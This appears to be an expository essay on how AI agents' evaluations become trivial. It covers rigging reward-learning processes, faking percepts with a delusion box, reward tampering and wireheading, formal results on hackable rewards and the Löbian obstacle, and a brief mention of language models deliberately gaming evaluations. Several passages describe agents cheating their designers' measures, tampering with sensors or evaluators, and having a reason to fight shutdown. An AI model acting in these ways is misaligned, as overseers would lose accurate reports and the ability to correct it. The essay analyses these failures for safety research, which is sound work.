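| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Lets the child choose the goal |

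Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1, so in the riggable case the child asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because asking her then gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1. The child does this even though asking the mother is worse under either reward function.

The same incentive can lead an agent to a goal that anything satisfies. Suppose a chess agent has to ask one of two coaches what counts as success. The strict coach always says that only a win counts, and the lenient coach always says that any result will do. The agent expects to win 60% of its games, so asking the strict coach is worth 0.6 and asking the lenient coach is worth 1. It therefore asks the lenient coach, and resigning on the first move then counts as success just as winning does.

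This resembles the hedonistic agent's choice of "return 1", because both agents score the future with a goal they don't yet have. But the chess agent only has to ask a question and doesn't need access to its own code. An observer might think it was trying to find out what its designers wanted.

Making the process unriggable limits how often this can happen, but the agent may still be able to choose when. Suppose a coin toss decides both the opponent and the goal. After heads, the agent faces a strong opponent and only a win counts. After tails, it faces a weak opponent and has the empty goal, under which any result counts. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. The process is unriggable because the agent gets the empty goal half the time whether or not it swaps them. If it beats strong opponents 20% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5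 × 1 = 0.6 if it leaves the goals alone and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if it swaps them. The agent therefore swaps them, so that it has the empty goal when it faces the strong opponent.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose designers tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

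One test of this idea uses a simulated agent on a small grid, where it can visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. Each move costs 0.1 points. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. An ordinary agent avoids asking, because until it asks, it gives each career a probability of one half. It takes the money and expects a score of 4.9, but it scores −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent whose goal is whatever its mother would have said goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

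This repair works only if designers can define the hypothetical situation, including what counts as asking a parent. It also has to exclude any influence the agent might have on the answer, and Armstrong and colleagues think a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Even then, the agent may not end up with a useful goal, because if nobody would have written anything in the envelope, it will correctly learn that it has no goal.

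### Expected utilities that don't converge

So far, the agent could calculate an expected utility for each action, but it may lose this ability if it considers too many possibilities. As the first section explained, de Blanc proved that expected utility is undefined for an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and has a utility function with no upper or lower limit.

For example, suppose an agent considers environments with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each environment adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows forever. Making the probabilities shrink faster would not prevent this for de Blanc's agent, because its probabilities stay above some limit that a program can compute, and he finds utilities that grow faster than any such limit shrinks.

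To do this, he lists all computer programs and takes the largest number that any of the first n outputs. As n increases, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often. He then constructs environments whose utilities are at least this large. Infinitely many of them have utilities greater than 1 divided by their probability, so each of these adds at least 1 to the sum.

More experience doesn't solve the problem, because De Blanc chooses environments that agree with everything the agent has seen so far, and that evidence can't make them less likely than they were at the start. If utility is bounded below but not above, the expected utility of each policy is either undefined or infinite. If it is infinite for every policy, they all tie.

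An agent could make its evaluation empty by improving its beliefs. While it considers only a finite number of environments, each with a finite utility, every expected utility is finite. It might then decide that ruling out all other environments was overconfident, and give some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate. If its utility function is unbounded, it can no longer use expected utility to choose between policies.

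De Blanc suggests three ways to avoid the problem besides putting limits on utility. The agent could consider fewer environments, or use a utility function that doesn't depend only on its percepts, in which case his proof wouldn't apply. It could also use certain utility functions that no program can compute.

Limits on utility make the sums converge, but they cause other problems. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, that such limits make the value of a choice depend oddly on the past and lead to bizarre advice near the limit. For example, an agent with a maximum utility of 1 that has already secured 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 more, however much good it could still do.

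Limits also don't guarantee a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. Suppose it gets 1/2 for acting at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It can rank any two steps, but no step is best, and if it keeps waiting forever it gets nothing. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference.

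### When one candidate goal is undefined

The same difficulty can arise with only two possibilities. An agent that is unsure of its goal can average several candidate utility functions, weighted by their probability, as Hibbard suggested. But if one candidate gives no scores at all, it can leave the average undefined. Philosophers have debated this problem in connection with nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad.

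Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, distinguishes nihilism from a "uniform" theory on which all options are equally good. Suppose an agent has two options, worth 10 and 4 according to the theory it finds most plausible. It gives this theory a probability of 99%, and gives 1% to a uniform theory on which both options are worth c. Their expected values are

0.99 × 10 + 0.01c = 9.9 + 0.01c

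0.99 × 4 + 0.01c = 3.96 + 0.01c

The first option is better by 5.94, whatever c is. Even if the agent were 99.9% sure of the uniform theory, the first option would still be better by 0.006. The uniform theory changes the ranking only if the agent is certain of it.

If the 1% goes to nihilism instead, the options get no value at all under that view, rather than equal value. The two expected values become 9.9 plus an undefined quantity and 3.96 plus an undefined quantity, so neither is defined. William MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) calls nihilism infectious for this reason. His *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) argues that any probability above zero is enough to cause the problem, and that a probability of exactly zero would be hard to justify for a view that many intelligent philosophers defend.

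Ordinary computer arithmetic behaves in the same way. Most programming languages have a value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. If a program includes this value in a weighted sum, the total is also "not a number", even if the value's weight is zero, because zero times "not a number" is still "not a number". An agent's programmers would have to tell it to leave the faulty candidate out.

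MacAskill's paper responds to an earlier argument by Ross for leaving nihilism out. Ross imagines someone who can send a runaway trolley left or right, and who takes only two theories seriously, nihilism and a moral theory that favours left. The moral theory gives a reason to go left, and nihilism gives no reason to go right, so nothing opposes the reason to go left. This argument compares reasons directly, so it doesn't need an expected value.

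MacAskill takes Ross to rely on a principle of dominance: if some theories that you find possible favour A over B, and none favours B over A, you should choose A. He objects that the principle doesn't account for how likely the theories are or how much is at stake. In his example, an egalitarian theory ranks three populations A, B and C in that order. On a second theory, C is better than A, and B can't be compared with either because it contains different people. The decision-maker is 99% sure of the second theory, and the difference between A and C matters 100 times more on that theory than on the egalitarian one. C therefore seems much better than A. But the principle favours A over B and B over C, because the second theory doesn't rank either pair. If the decision-maker's preferences mustn't be circular, C then can't be better than A.

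His second objection is that the principle can itself produce a circular ranking. He describes a world government that must choose between three policies on population and natural resources. One theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. Each theory treats the other two pairs as incomparable. The principle therefore favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In correspondence, Ross suggested a narrower principle: you should take an action if, according to some theories you find possible, you have most reason to take it, and no theory you find possible gives you any reason not to. MacAskill argues that this version fails too.

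Both of MacAskill's counterexamples use theories that rank some options but not others. A candidate that ranks nothing is easier to handle, because the agent can delete it and divide its probability among the rest. If the rest all give comparable scores, the agent's preferences won't form a cycle. But a candidate that ranked only one trivial pair of options, such as two colours of paint, would escape deletion and still leave the other expected values undefined. The agent therefore also needs a way to handle partial gaps. MacAskill thinks there is a solution, but that only some theories of how to choose between incomparable options can use it.

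Infinite values cause a similar problem. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but gives a small probability to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is then minus infinity. If he also gives some probability to a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, the expected value of not lying is minus infinity too. If he allows that each option might also be infinitely right, he has to add plus and minus infinity, which leaves both expected values undefined.

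MacAskill and colleagues reply that this problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty, because someone who gives any probability to an infinitely good heaven faces the same difficulty. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution. One suggestion is to treat theories with absolute prohibitions as only ranking the options, without measuring how much better one option is than another. The agent can then combine the theories with a voting rule, so no infinite number enters the calculation.

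### Trusting all of one's own proofs

Some theorists have studied agents that take an action only if they can prove it is good. Such an agent doesn't need expected utilities, but it faces a different problem when it wants to build an improved version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, call agents "tiling" if they will approve successors much like themselves, which can approve successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

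Suppose the agent does its reasoning in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. It is considering a faster successor that also uses T and also acts only on proof. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then it is good.
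3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be good.

T can't prove the second step in general unless T is inconsistent, although the step looks harmless because the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let Prov(P) be the statement that T proves P. The logician Martin Löb showed in a paper published in 1955 that if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P.

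The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if Prov(L), then P". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if Prov(L), then P". T can also verify its own proofs, so it proves Prov(L). Putting these together, T proves P. All this reasoning can take place within T, so T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
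3. By assumption, T proves "if Prov(P), then P". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if Prov(L), then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves Prov(L), and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose the agent adds to its theory, for every sentence P, the axiom that if the enlarged theory (including all these new axioms) proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every sentence. For example, it proves that resigning is a good move in every chess position, and also that resigning is a bad one.

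Every action now passes the agent's test. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first, much as the choice of an agent with a constant utility function depends on a tie-breaking rule. The agent's stored goal may still be to win at chess, but the goal no longer influences its choices, because it can prove that any move achieves that goal.

An agent could avoid this change by checking it carefully, because Löb's argument is short and the original theory T can prove that the enlarged theory is inconsistent. The danger is greater for an agent that adds such axioms one at a time, or that comes to trust its own conclusions in general without stating that trust as an axiom it can examine.

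Refusing the axioms keeps the agent's reasoning consistent, but then it can't complete the argument for building an equally capable successor, a problem called the "Löbian obstacle". *Tiling agents*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the trust the agent lacks here as the ability to prove that whatever later agents conclude will be true. The agent still prefers some outcomes to others without this ability.

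An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₁ be a theory T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. If T is sound, these theories are consistent, because the axioms added to each one concern only the theories before it. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and the chain ends after a fixed number of steps.

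Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for ways to avoid this decline. One way is to add a number, κ, whose value the theory doesn't specify. If κ is greater than zero, the agent may assume that whatever its theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose its goal is to prevent a disaster for the next κ steps. If its successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. That is enough, because building the successor takes one step. Both agents can use the same axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent assumes only something slightly weaker than what its successor has proved.

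They regard this as a partial solution, and leave open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. Such an agent may not face the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would tile. They sketch some first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent can approve a successor that it expects to do better, without proving that the successor will always be right. But it must be able to calculate that expectation, so it is again exposed to the problems of unbounded utilities and undefined candidates.

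## How this failure differs from reward hacking

A chess agent that has replaced its evaluator with "return 1" gets a perfect score however badly it plays. So does an agent that has rigged its sensors to report a win after every game. People often call both reward hacking, but the first agent has altered its evaluator while the second has altered the evaluator's input, and a repair that stops one may not stop the other.

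### From the board to the score

A chess agent chooses each action through a chain of steps. It receives a percept of the position on the board, its evaluator turns the percept into a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. That action changes the board, and the chain starts again.

Suppose the designers want a chess agent to win but reward it for every check it gives. The agent may keep giving check until the game ends in a draw, because checkmate would end the rewards. Its percepts are accurate and its evaluator counts the checks correctly. The fault is in the rule, which rewards checks rather than wins. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, and an agent can do it knowingly. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent language models that reason about how people will evaluate them and deliberately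 misbehave to get a high reward.

An agent can also fake the percept. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a judge who watches the board and sends out a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only

observed reward = d(judge's reward)

where d stands for whatever happens to the reward on the way. Normally d passes it on unchanged. If the agent tampers with its sensors so that they always report 1, then d turns every reward into 1, including the −1 for a loss. The agent's utility function still works, and if a −1 ever got through, the function would score it as −1.

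With "return 1", the error comes one step later. The percept correctly records a loss, but the evaluator still scores it 1.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish these last two cases. They use "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and don't count this as self-modification. The chess agent's command is a hedonistic self-modification because it changes the utility function. Their theorem about realistic agents covers only changes of this kind. They point out that it doesn't show the agent will refrain from altering the chessboard program so that it gives reward for lost games. If a realistic agent's utility function returns the reward it receives, the agent may refuse to change that function to "return 1" and still fake its percepts.

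### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study faked percepts with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can send the box a program, and the box runs every observation through that program before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

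A reinforcement-learning agent scores each step by the reward in its observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 if it is fairly confident that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

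A goal-seeking agent gets a score of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score's value halves with each step of delay. The agent programs the box to show those observations as soon as possible. If the box can do this in 3 steps and reaching the real goal would take 10, the agent prefers the box as long as the chance of it working is above 1/128.

A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box produce a predictable sequence.

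A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It learns little from the box, because it already knows what its own program will show, but it can still learn from the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. They argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

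The three agents that use the box keep their evaluators intact, because no agent can modify itself in this part of the paper. The box changes the utility function's input but not how the function scores it. The reinforcement-learning agent still scores a reward of 1 above a reward of 0, which is why it programs the box to show 1. It would also lose reward if an engineer disconnected the box. Ring and Orseau later let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and argue that under some simplifying conditions the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

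Checking self-modifications would not stop such an agent from using the delusion box, because it can fake its observations without rewriting its own code. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, could use the box.

### Why nobody can hack a constant measure

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that sets it apart from a trivial evaluation. They compare two reward functions, which can be the true reward and a proxy, meaning the measure that the agent actually optimises. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

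J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

In the paper's cleaning example, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone (1 point) than for cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), even though the true rewards are 1 and 2.

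If the proxy gives the robot 0.3 points whatever it cleans, then J₂ is 0.3 for every policy. J₂(π) > J₂(π′) is therefore never true, and the pair is unhackable. The same argument works for any constant proxy and any true reward.

An agent cannot gain by a constant measure, so it cannot gain by that measure while losing by the true one. This makes a constant proxy unhackable, but the agent may still behave badly. Under the constant, a robot that cleans the whole house and one that cleans nothing are equally good, and the robot can switch from the first policy to the second without violating the definition. A constant proxy is also unhackable with respect to a reward for making the house dirtier, so the owner cannot predict what the robot will do from the fact that the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call this case relatively uninteresting and look for unhackable pairs in which neither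 function is trivial.

They find that unhackable pairs are rare if the agent can choose its actions at random. Suppose the true reward gives a point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or not, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy and lower by the true reward. But a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 by both measures, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. The first robot scores higher by the proxy and lower by the true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

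Their first theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must rank every policy in the same order. So if the true reward ranks some policies above others, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements that an agent would be very unlikely to come across while optimising the proxy.

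The result about constants applies to an agent whose evaluation is already trivial, not to the step that made it trivial. In the earlier chess example, keeping the current function scored 5 by both the hedonistic agent's measure and its designers' measure. Installing "return 1" scored 10 by the agent's measure and 1.4 by the designers'. The two measures rank these options in opposite orders, so they form a hackable pair if the total that the agent maximises counts as the proxy. Reward hacking can therefore lead an agent to an unhackable evaluation. An agent's evaluation can also become trivial by accident, without reward hacking, as when a faulty update overwrites its utility function.

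### Telling the failures apart

Three questions help separate the cases: whether the evaluator still distinguishes between outcomes, whether the agent's earlier evaluator would have rated the change favourably, and whether the agent still has a reason to act. The table gives the answers for the chess agent.

| Failure | Does the evaluator still discriminate? | Would the earlier evaluator have approved? | Is there still a reason to act? |
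|---|---|---|---|
| Giving endless checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, to give more checks |
| Faking the percept | Yes | Only if it scores percepts and not the board | Yes, to keep up the fake |
| Installing "return 1" | No | No | Only if actions affect how long the agent runs |

Engineers could test whether the stored evaluator still discriminates between outcomes by giving it the records of a won game and a lost game, bypassing the agent's sensors. An evaluator that counts checks would usually score the two games differently, though for the wrong reason. The evaluator behind the rigged sensors would score the win above the loss. An evaluator rewritten as "return 1" would give both games the same score.

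Asking whether an agent's old utility function approves of a change shows how the agent reached its present state, but not whether its evaluation is now trivial. Omohundro's agent, which wants its stored utility function to have the value zero, approves of overwriting that function with a constant, and afterwards it no longer ranks any outcome above another. The hedonistic chess agent also chose its new function, but the change would have scored badly under its old one.

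An agent can also have no reason to act while its evaluator is still intact. Suppose an agent's only goal was to win one game, and it has won. Nothing it does now can change its score, but if it were offered a choice between winning and losing that game again, its evaluator would still score the win higher. An agent whose evaluator is just "return 1" would have no preference between the two.

### What a better reward rule can fix

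If the designers reward winning instead of giving check, the agent no longer gains anything from endless checks and stops giving them. But a better reward rule doesn't stop a hedonistic agent from replacing its evaluation function with "return 1". In the worked example, the agent deleted a function that its designers were happy with.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for ways to keep an agent from tampering even with a well-designed process for learning rewards. It mentions one case where an agent that maximises its observed reward has no incentive to alter its reward function: when the function already gives every state the maximum reward. Designers can't use this as a remedy, because such a function is already trivial.

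The designers might instead add a penalty for changing the utility function. This fails with the hedonistic agent because it uses the new function to score even the step on which it makes the change. The penalty is part of the old function, so the agent never counts it. If the change took effect one step later, the penalty would apply once. But utilities in this model can't fall below 0, so the penalty could only reduce that step's score to 0. The change would still be worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for good play.

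A realistic agent would refuse the change even without a penalty, but its design doesn't fix a bad rule. If the rule rewarded checks, the agent would keep giving them endlessly.

Faked percepts need a different repair. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that uses its rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward its sensors will report and the reward the true utility function would give. It may take an action only if these predictions match in every state the action might lead to.

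For example, a chess agent that doesn't yet know which positions are wins might think a position's true reward is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but be almost certain that its sensors will report 1 if it rigs them. The two probabilities for a reward of 1, one third and nearly one, don't match, so the agent isn't allowed to rig the sensors. Its designers don't have to list the ways of cheating in advance, but they must build an agent whose two predictions agree whenever the sensors are working properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly.

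Everitt and Hutter's rule would not stop an agent from changing its utility function to "return 1". If the agent left its sensors alone, the reports would still match the true rewards, so the action would pass the check. They leave that problem to the companion paper on self-modification, which leaves faked percepts to their paper.

### Cases that blur the line

The chess agent installs "return 1" through a bug in its text interface, which looks much like exploiting a loose rule. In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a similar bug in some versions of a Super Mario game. A player can run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent might use this to set its own score. The designers could fix either bug, but the agent would still have an incentive to make the change.

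The later paper also draws its main distinction differently, using "reward tampering" for any inappropriate influence on the process that produces rewards. This includes tampering with the reward function or its inputs, but not "gaming" a function that the agent leaves alone. By this definition, "return 1" and the rigged sensors are both reward tampering, but the endless checks are not.

Tampering with a reward function doesn't have to make it trivial. The later paper gives an example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step its reward is

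(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

The user wants the reward function's diamond setting to be +1 and its rock setting to be −1, but the agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user would correct the settings. The agent can also switch each setting between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does best by making both settings +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it gets a reward of 3 a step, although the intended function would give 1 − 2 = −1. The agent has rewritten its evaluator, but the new one still ranks outcomes, because three objects score higher than two. If the agent could have installed any function, it could have chosen a constant, which would score every outcome the same.

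Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that the distinction between tampering and gaming is somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state of the environment records the effects of tampering. On this view, an agent that tampers has found a gap in the specification. This describes an agent well if the original reward function keeps scoring it, but it fits the hedonistic agent less well, because that agent deletes the prohibition before it can lower the agent's score.

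The boundary between percept and evaluator also depends on how someone describes the system. Suppose a separate program reads the board, determines who won, and sends the result to the agent, and the agent makes this program report a win for every position. The agent has faked its percepts if the program counts as part of the environment, but it has installed a constant function if the program counts as part of the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their later paper. In the rocks and diamonds example, the agent counts as tampering with a reward function only because the designers treat certain squares of the grid as settings of that function.

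A delusion box could also make evaluation trivial without changing the evaluator. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent gives the box a program at every step and has to keep choosing a good one. Suppose instead that the agent could lock the box so that it showed a reward of 1 forever, whatever the agent did next. Every policy would then have the same value. The agent's utility function could still rank other rewards, but it would never receive any. The difference from "return 1" would matter mainly for repair, because engineers could restore this agent's preferences by breaking open the box.

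Writers use "wireheading" in different ways, so the term doesn't settle where to draw the line between evaluator trivialisation and reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean subverting evidence or reward. Their later paper reports that some authors use it for tampering with the code or output of the reward function. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* applies it whenever something stimulates an agent's reward mechanism directly without the agent achieving its goals. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for agents that manipulate the measurement process instead of doing the task.

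*Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes classical wireheading as an agent taking an action because it sees that the action would increase its reward signal, even though the increase doesn't reflect anything good in the world. According to the post, a cleaning robot would reject every case of wireheading if it judged its plans by its current model of what is valuable. This is true if value in that model depends on how much rubbish is lying around, but if it depends on the camera image showing a clean floor, the robot could still cover its camera with a picture of one.

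Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* looks for a definition that fits people's intuitions about examples. He imagines an AI system that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. It would clearly be wireheading if it rewrote its own reward counter, set all the world's barometers to read high, or built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would fail to do what people wanted, but Armstrong doesn't think it would be wireheading. The system would have changed the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as its intended task.

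He concludes that an agent is wireheading when it takes control of a measuring system that is much smaller than what the system is supposed to measure. "Much smaller" is a matter of degree. The domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, and there is no particular size at which the agent would stop wireheading. Whether the agent is wireheading also depends on what people want, because if they cared only about the barometer readings, it would be doing its job.

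Armstrong's examples are hard to classify as wireheading or not, but most are easy to classify by whether the evaluator still distinguishes between outcomes. The system that builds domes, for example, prefers higher readings to lower ones, whatever size the domes are. Some cases are still intermediate. An evaluator might score every outcome at 1 except the agent's own shutdown, which it scores at 0. Such an evaluator would be trivial for almost every choice the agent faced, but it would still give the agent a reason to fight its operators.

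### Why change the utility function and not the beliefs?

A hedonistic agent expects more from the utility function "return 1" because that function will score the future more generously. It could apparently get the same benefit by changing its beliefs through its expectation operator, which averages scores over everything the agent thinks might happen. If a survival agent rewrote this operator to treat survival as certain, it would expect the maximum total without protecting itself. Researchers have disputed why an agent willing to alter its utility function would leave its expectation operator alone.

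A common answer is that the agent uses its present expectation operator to decide whether to change that operator. The survival agent in the earlier example expects a total of about 6.9 when it faces a 5% chance of shutdown before each new step. If it made itself believe that shutdown was impossible, it would expect 10, but it now believes that the real chance would still be 5%. The false belief might also stop it from taking precautions that would have raised its expected total to about 9.2, in which case the change would leave that total about 2.3 lower.

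Critics reply that the same defence applies to the utility function. An agent that judges a new utility function by its present one will refuse "return 1", so the defence doesn't explain why an agent would change one part and not the other. Defenders of the distinction point to agents that maximise an external reward. Such an agent may have no utility function with which to judge the change. Seizing the source of the reward increases the reward, but changing a belief about the reward does not. This explains why an agent would take over a reward channel, but not why it would rewrite its own evaluator.

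An agent might trivialise its evaluator by accident if it failed to recognise itself. Imagine a robot that gets a reward for each blue pixel its camera sees. It notices that its rewards closely follow a number computed by a program running somewhere in its environment. It changes the program to return a large number, without realising that the program is its own code. The robot then gets the same large number whatever it sees, and has no reason to look for blue things. It could damage its expectation operator in the same way.

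The hedonistic value function suggests a simpler explanation for deliberate changes. It uses the agent's present beliefs to average the scores that its future utility functions would give, so the agent can gain by changing its utility function but not by changing its beliefs. Designers could reverse this by building an agent that used its future beliefs and its present utility function. That agent would value the false belief in the survival example at 10 and adopt it. Utility functions are therefore not especially easy to corrupt. An agent is tempted to change whichever part, its beliefs or its utility function, it takes from its future self when judging the change.

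### Whether a collapse could act as a safety valve

Some people have seen a benefit in reward tampering. The AI researcher Joscha Bach proposed a "Lebowski theorem", according to which a superintelligent system won't take on any task that is harder than tampering with its own reward. If that is right, a system clever enough to tamper might do so and stop trying to become cleverer, which would offer some protection. Moderate progress in preventing tampering could then be more dangerous than very little progress, since a system that couldn't tamper easily would have to become more capable before it could.

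This argument depends on the system's goal after it has tampered. If its evaluator is intact, as with the delusion box, it has a reason to protect its source of reward from its operators. If its goal is to keep a current flowing through a certain wire for as long as possible, it might gather all the energy it can reach, so tampering need not make it less ambitious. A system whose goal covered only the next few moments might instead burn itself out by running a high voltage through the wire.

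A completely trivial evaluation seems a better candidate for a safety valve because it would remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent stop acting. An agent that ranks no outcome above another does whatever its tie-breaking rule selects, and if it controls powerful machinery, arbitrary actions could do a lot of damage. Any other programs it had built before its evaluation became trivial would also go on pursuing the goals it gave them.

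Even a harmless collapse would protect people only for a while. Developers would see that the system had stopped doing useful work, switch it off and try another design. They want systems that work, so they have a commercial reason to block the easy ways of tampering whether or not safety researchers help them.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal for models that learn to hack their rewards in training. Developers would try to steer the resulting motives towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking, then satisfy that motive when the model is in use, which might reduce reward hacking. The model's evaluation must still distinguish between outcomes, because developers can satisfy a desire for reward only if the model prefers having enough reward to having too little.

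## Whether standard formal models of agents rule it out

A realistic agent refuses "return 1" because its designers gave it a particular value function. Theorists built most standard models of agents for other purposes, such as defining rational choice or ideal learning, but they can still exclude a trivial evaluation in three ways. A model excludes it by axiom if it defines a rational agent as preferring at least one thing to another. A model excludes it by construction if none of the agent's actions can change its evaluator. A model excludes it by incentive if the agent has such an action but expects to do worse by taking it.

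An axiom would let an engineer call the chess agent irrational once it runs "return 1", but it would not stop the program from running. Removing the command from the text interface would prevent the change unless the agent found another way to access the same memory. A realistic value function would leave the command available but make it unattractive.

### Axioms of rational preference

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. Textbooks usually list four conditions for any gambles A, B and C:

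- **Completeness:** the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.

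The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not exclude a trivial evaluation, because an agent that is indifferent between all gambles satisfies every one of them. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks every gamble as equally good. Continuity applies only to strict preferences, and the agent has none. Independence holds because the agent is indifferent between any two gambles, both before and after each is mixed with a third. A constant function such as "return 1" represents these preferences.

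Leonard Savage's axioms rule out evaluator trivialisation. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences between acts. His fifth postulate, P5, requires the agent to strictly prefer at least one act to another. He needed this condition to measure the agent's beliefs. For example, we can test whether an agent thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting it choose which one to bet on, with the same prize for either bet. If the agent doesn't prefer winning the prize to going without, it will be indifferent between the bets whatever it believes about the weather.

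P5 applies to one preference relation at a time. Before the chess agent uses the command, it prefers winning to losing, so its preferences satisfy P5, but afterwards they violate it. None of Savage's axioms relates the earlier preferences to the later ones, so under the theory the changed agent is irrational, but the change itself is not an irrational choice. Omohundro's agent, which wants its stored utility function to have the value zero, satisfies P5 until it overwrites that function.

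The strict preference that P5 requires may also be about things the agent can no longer bring about. The household robot locked out of the attic still prefers a clean attic to a dirty one, even though it ranks all its remaining options equally.

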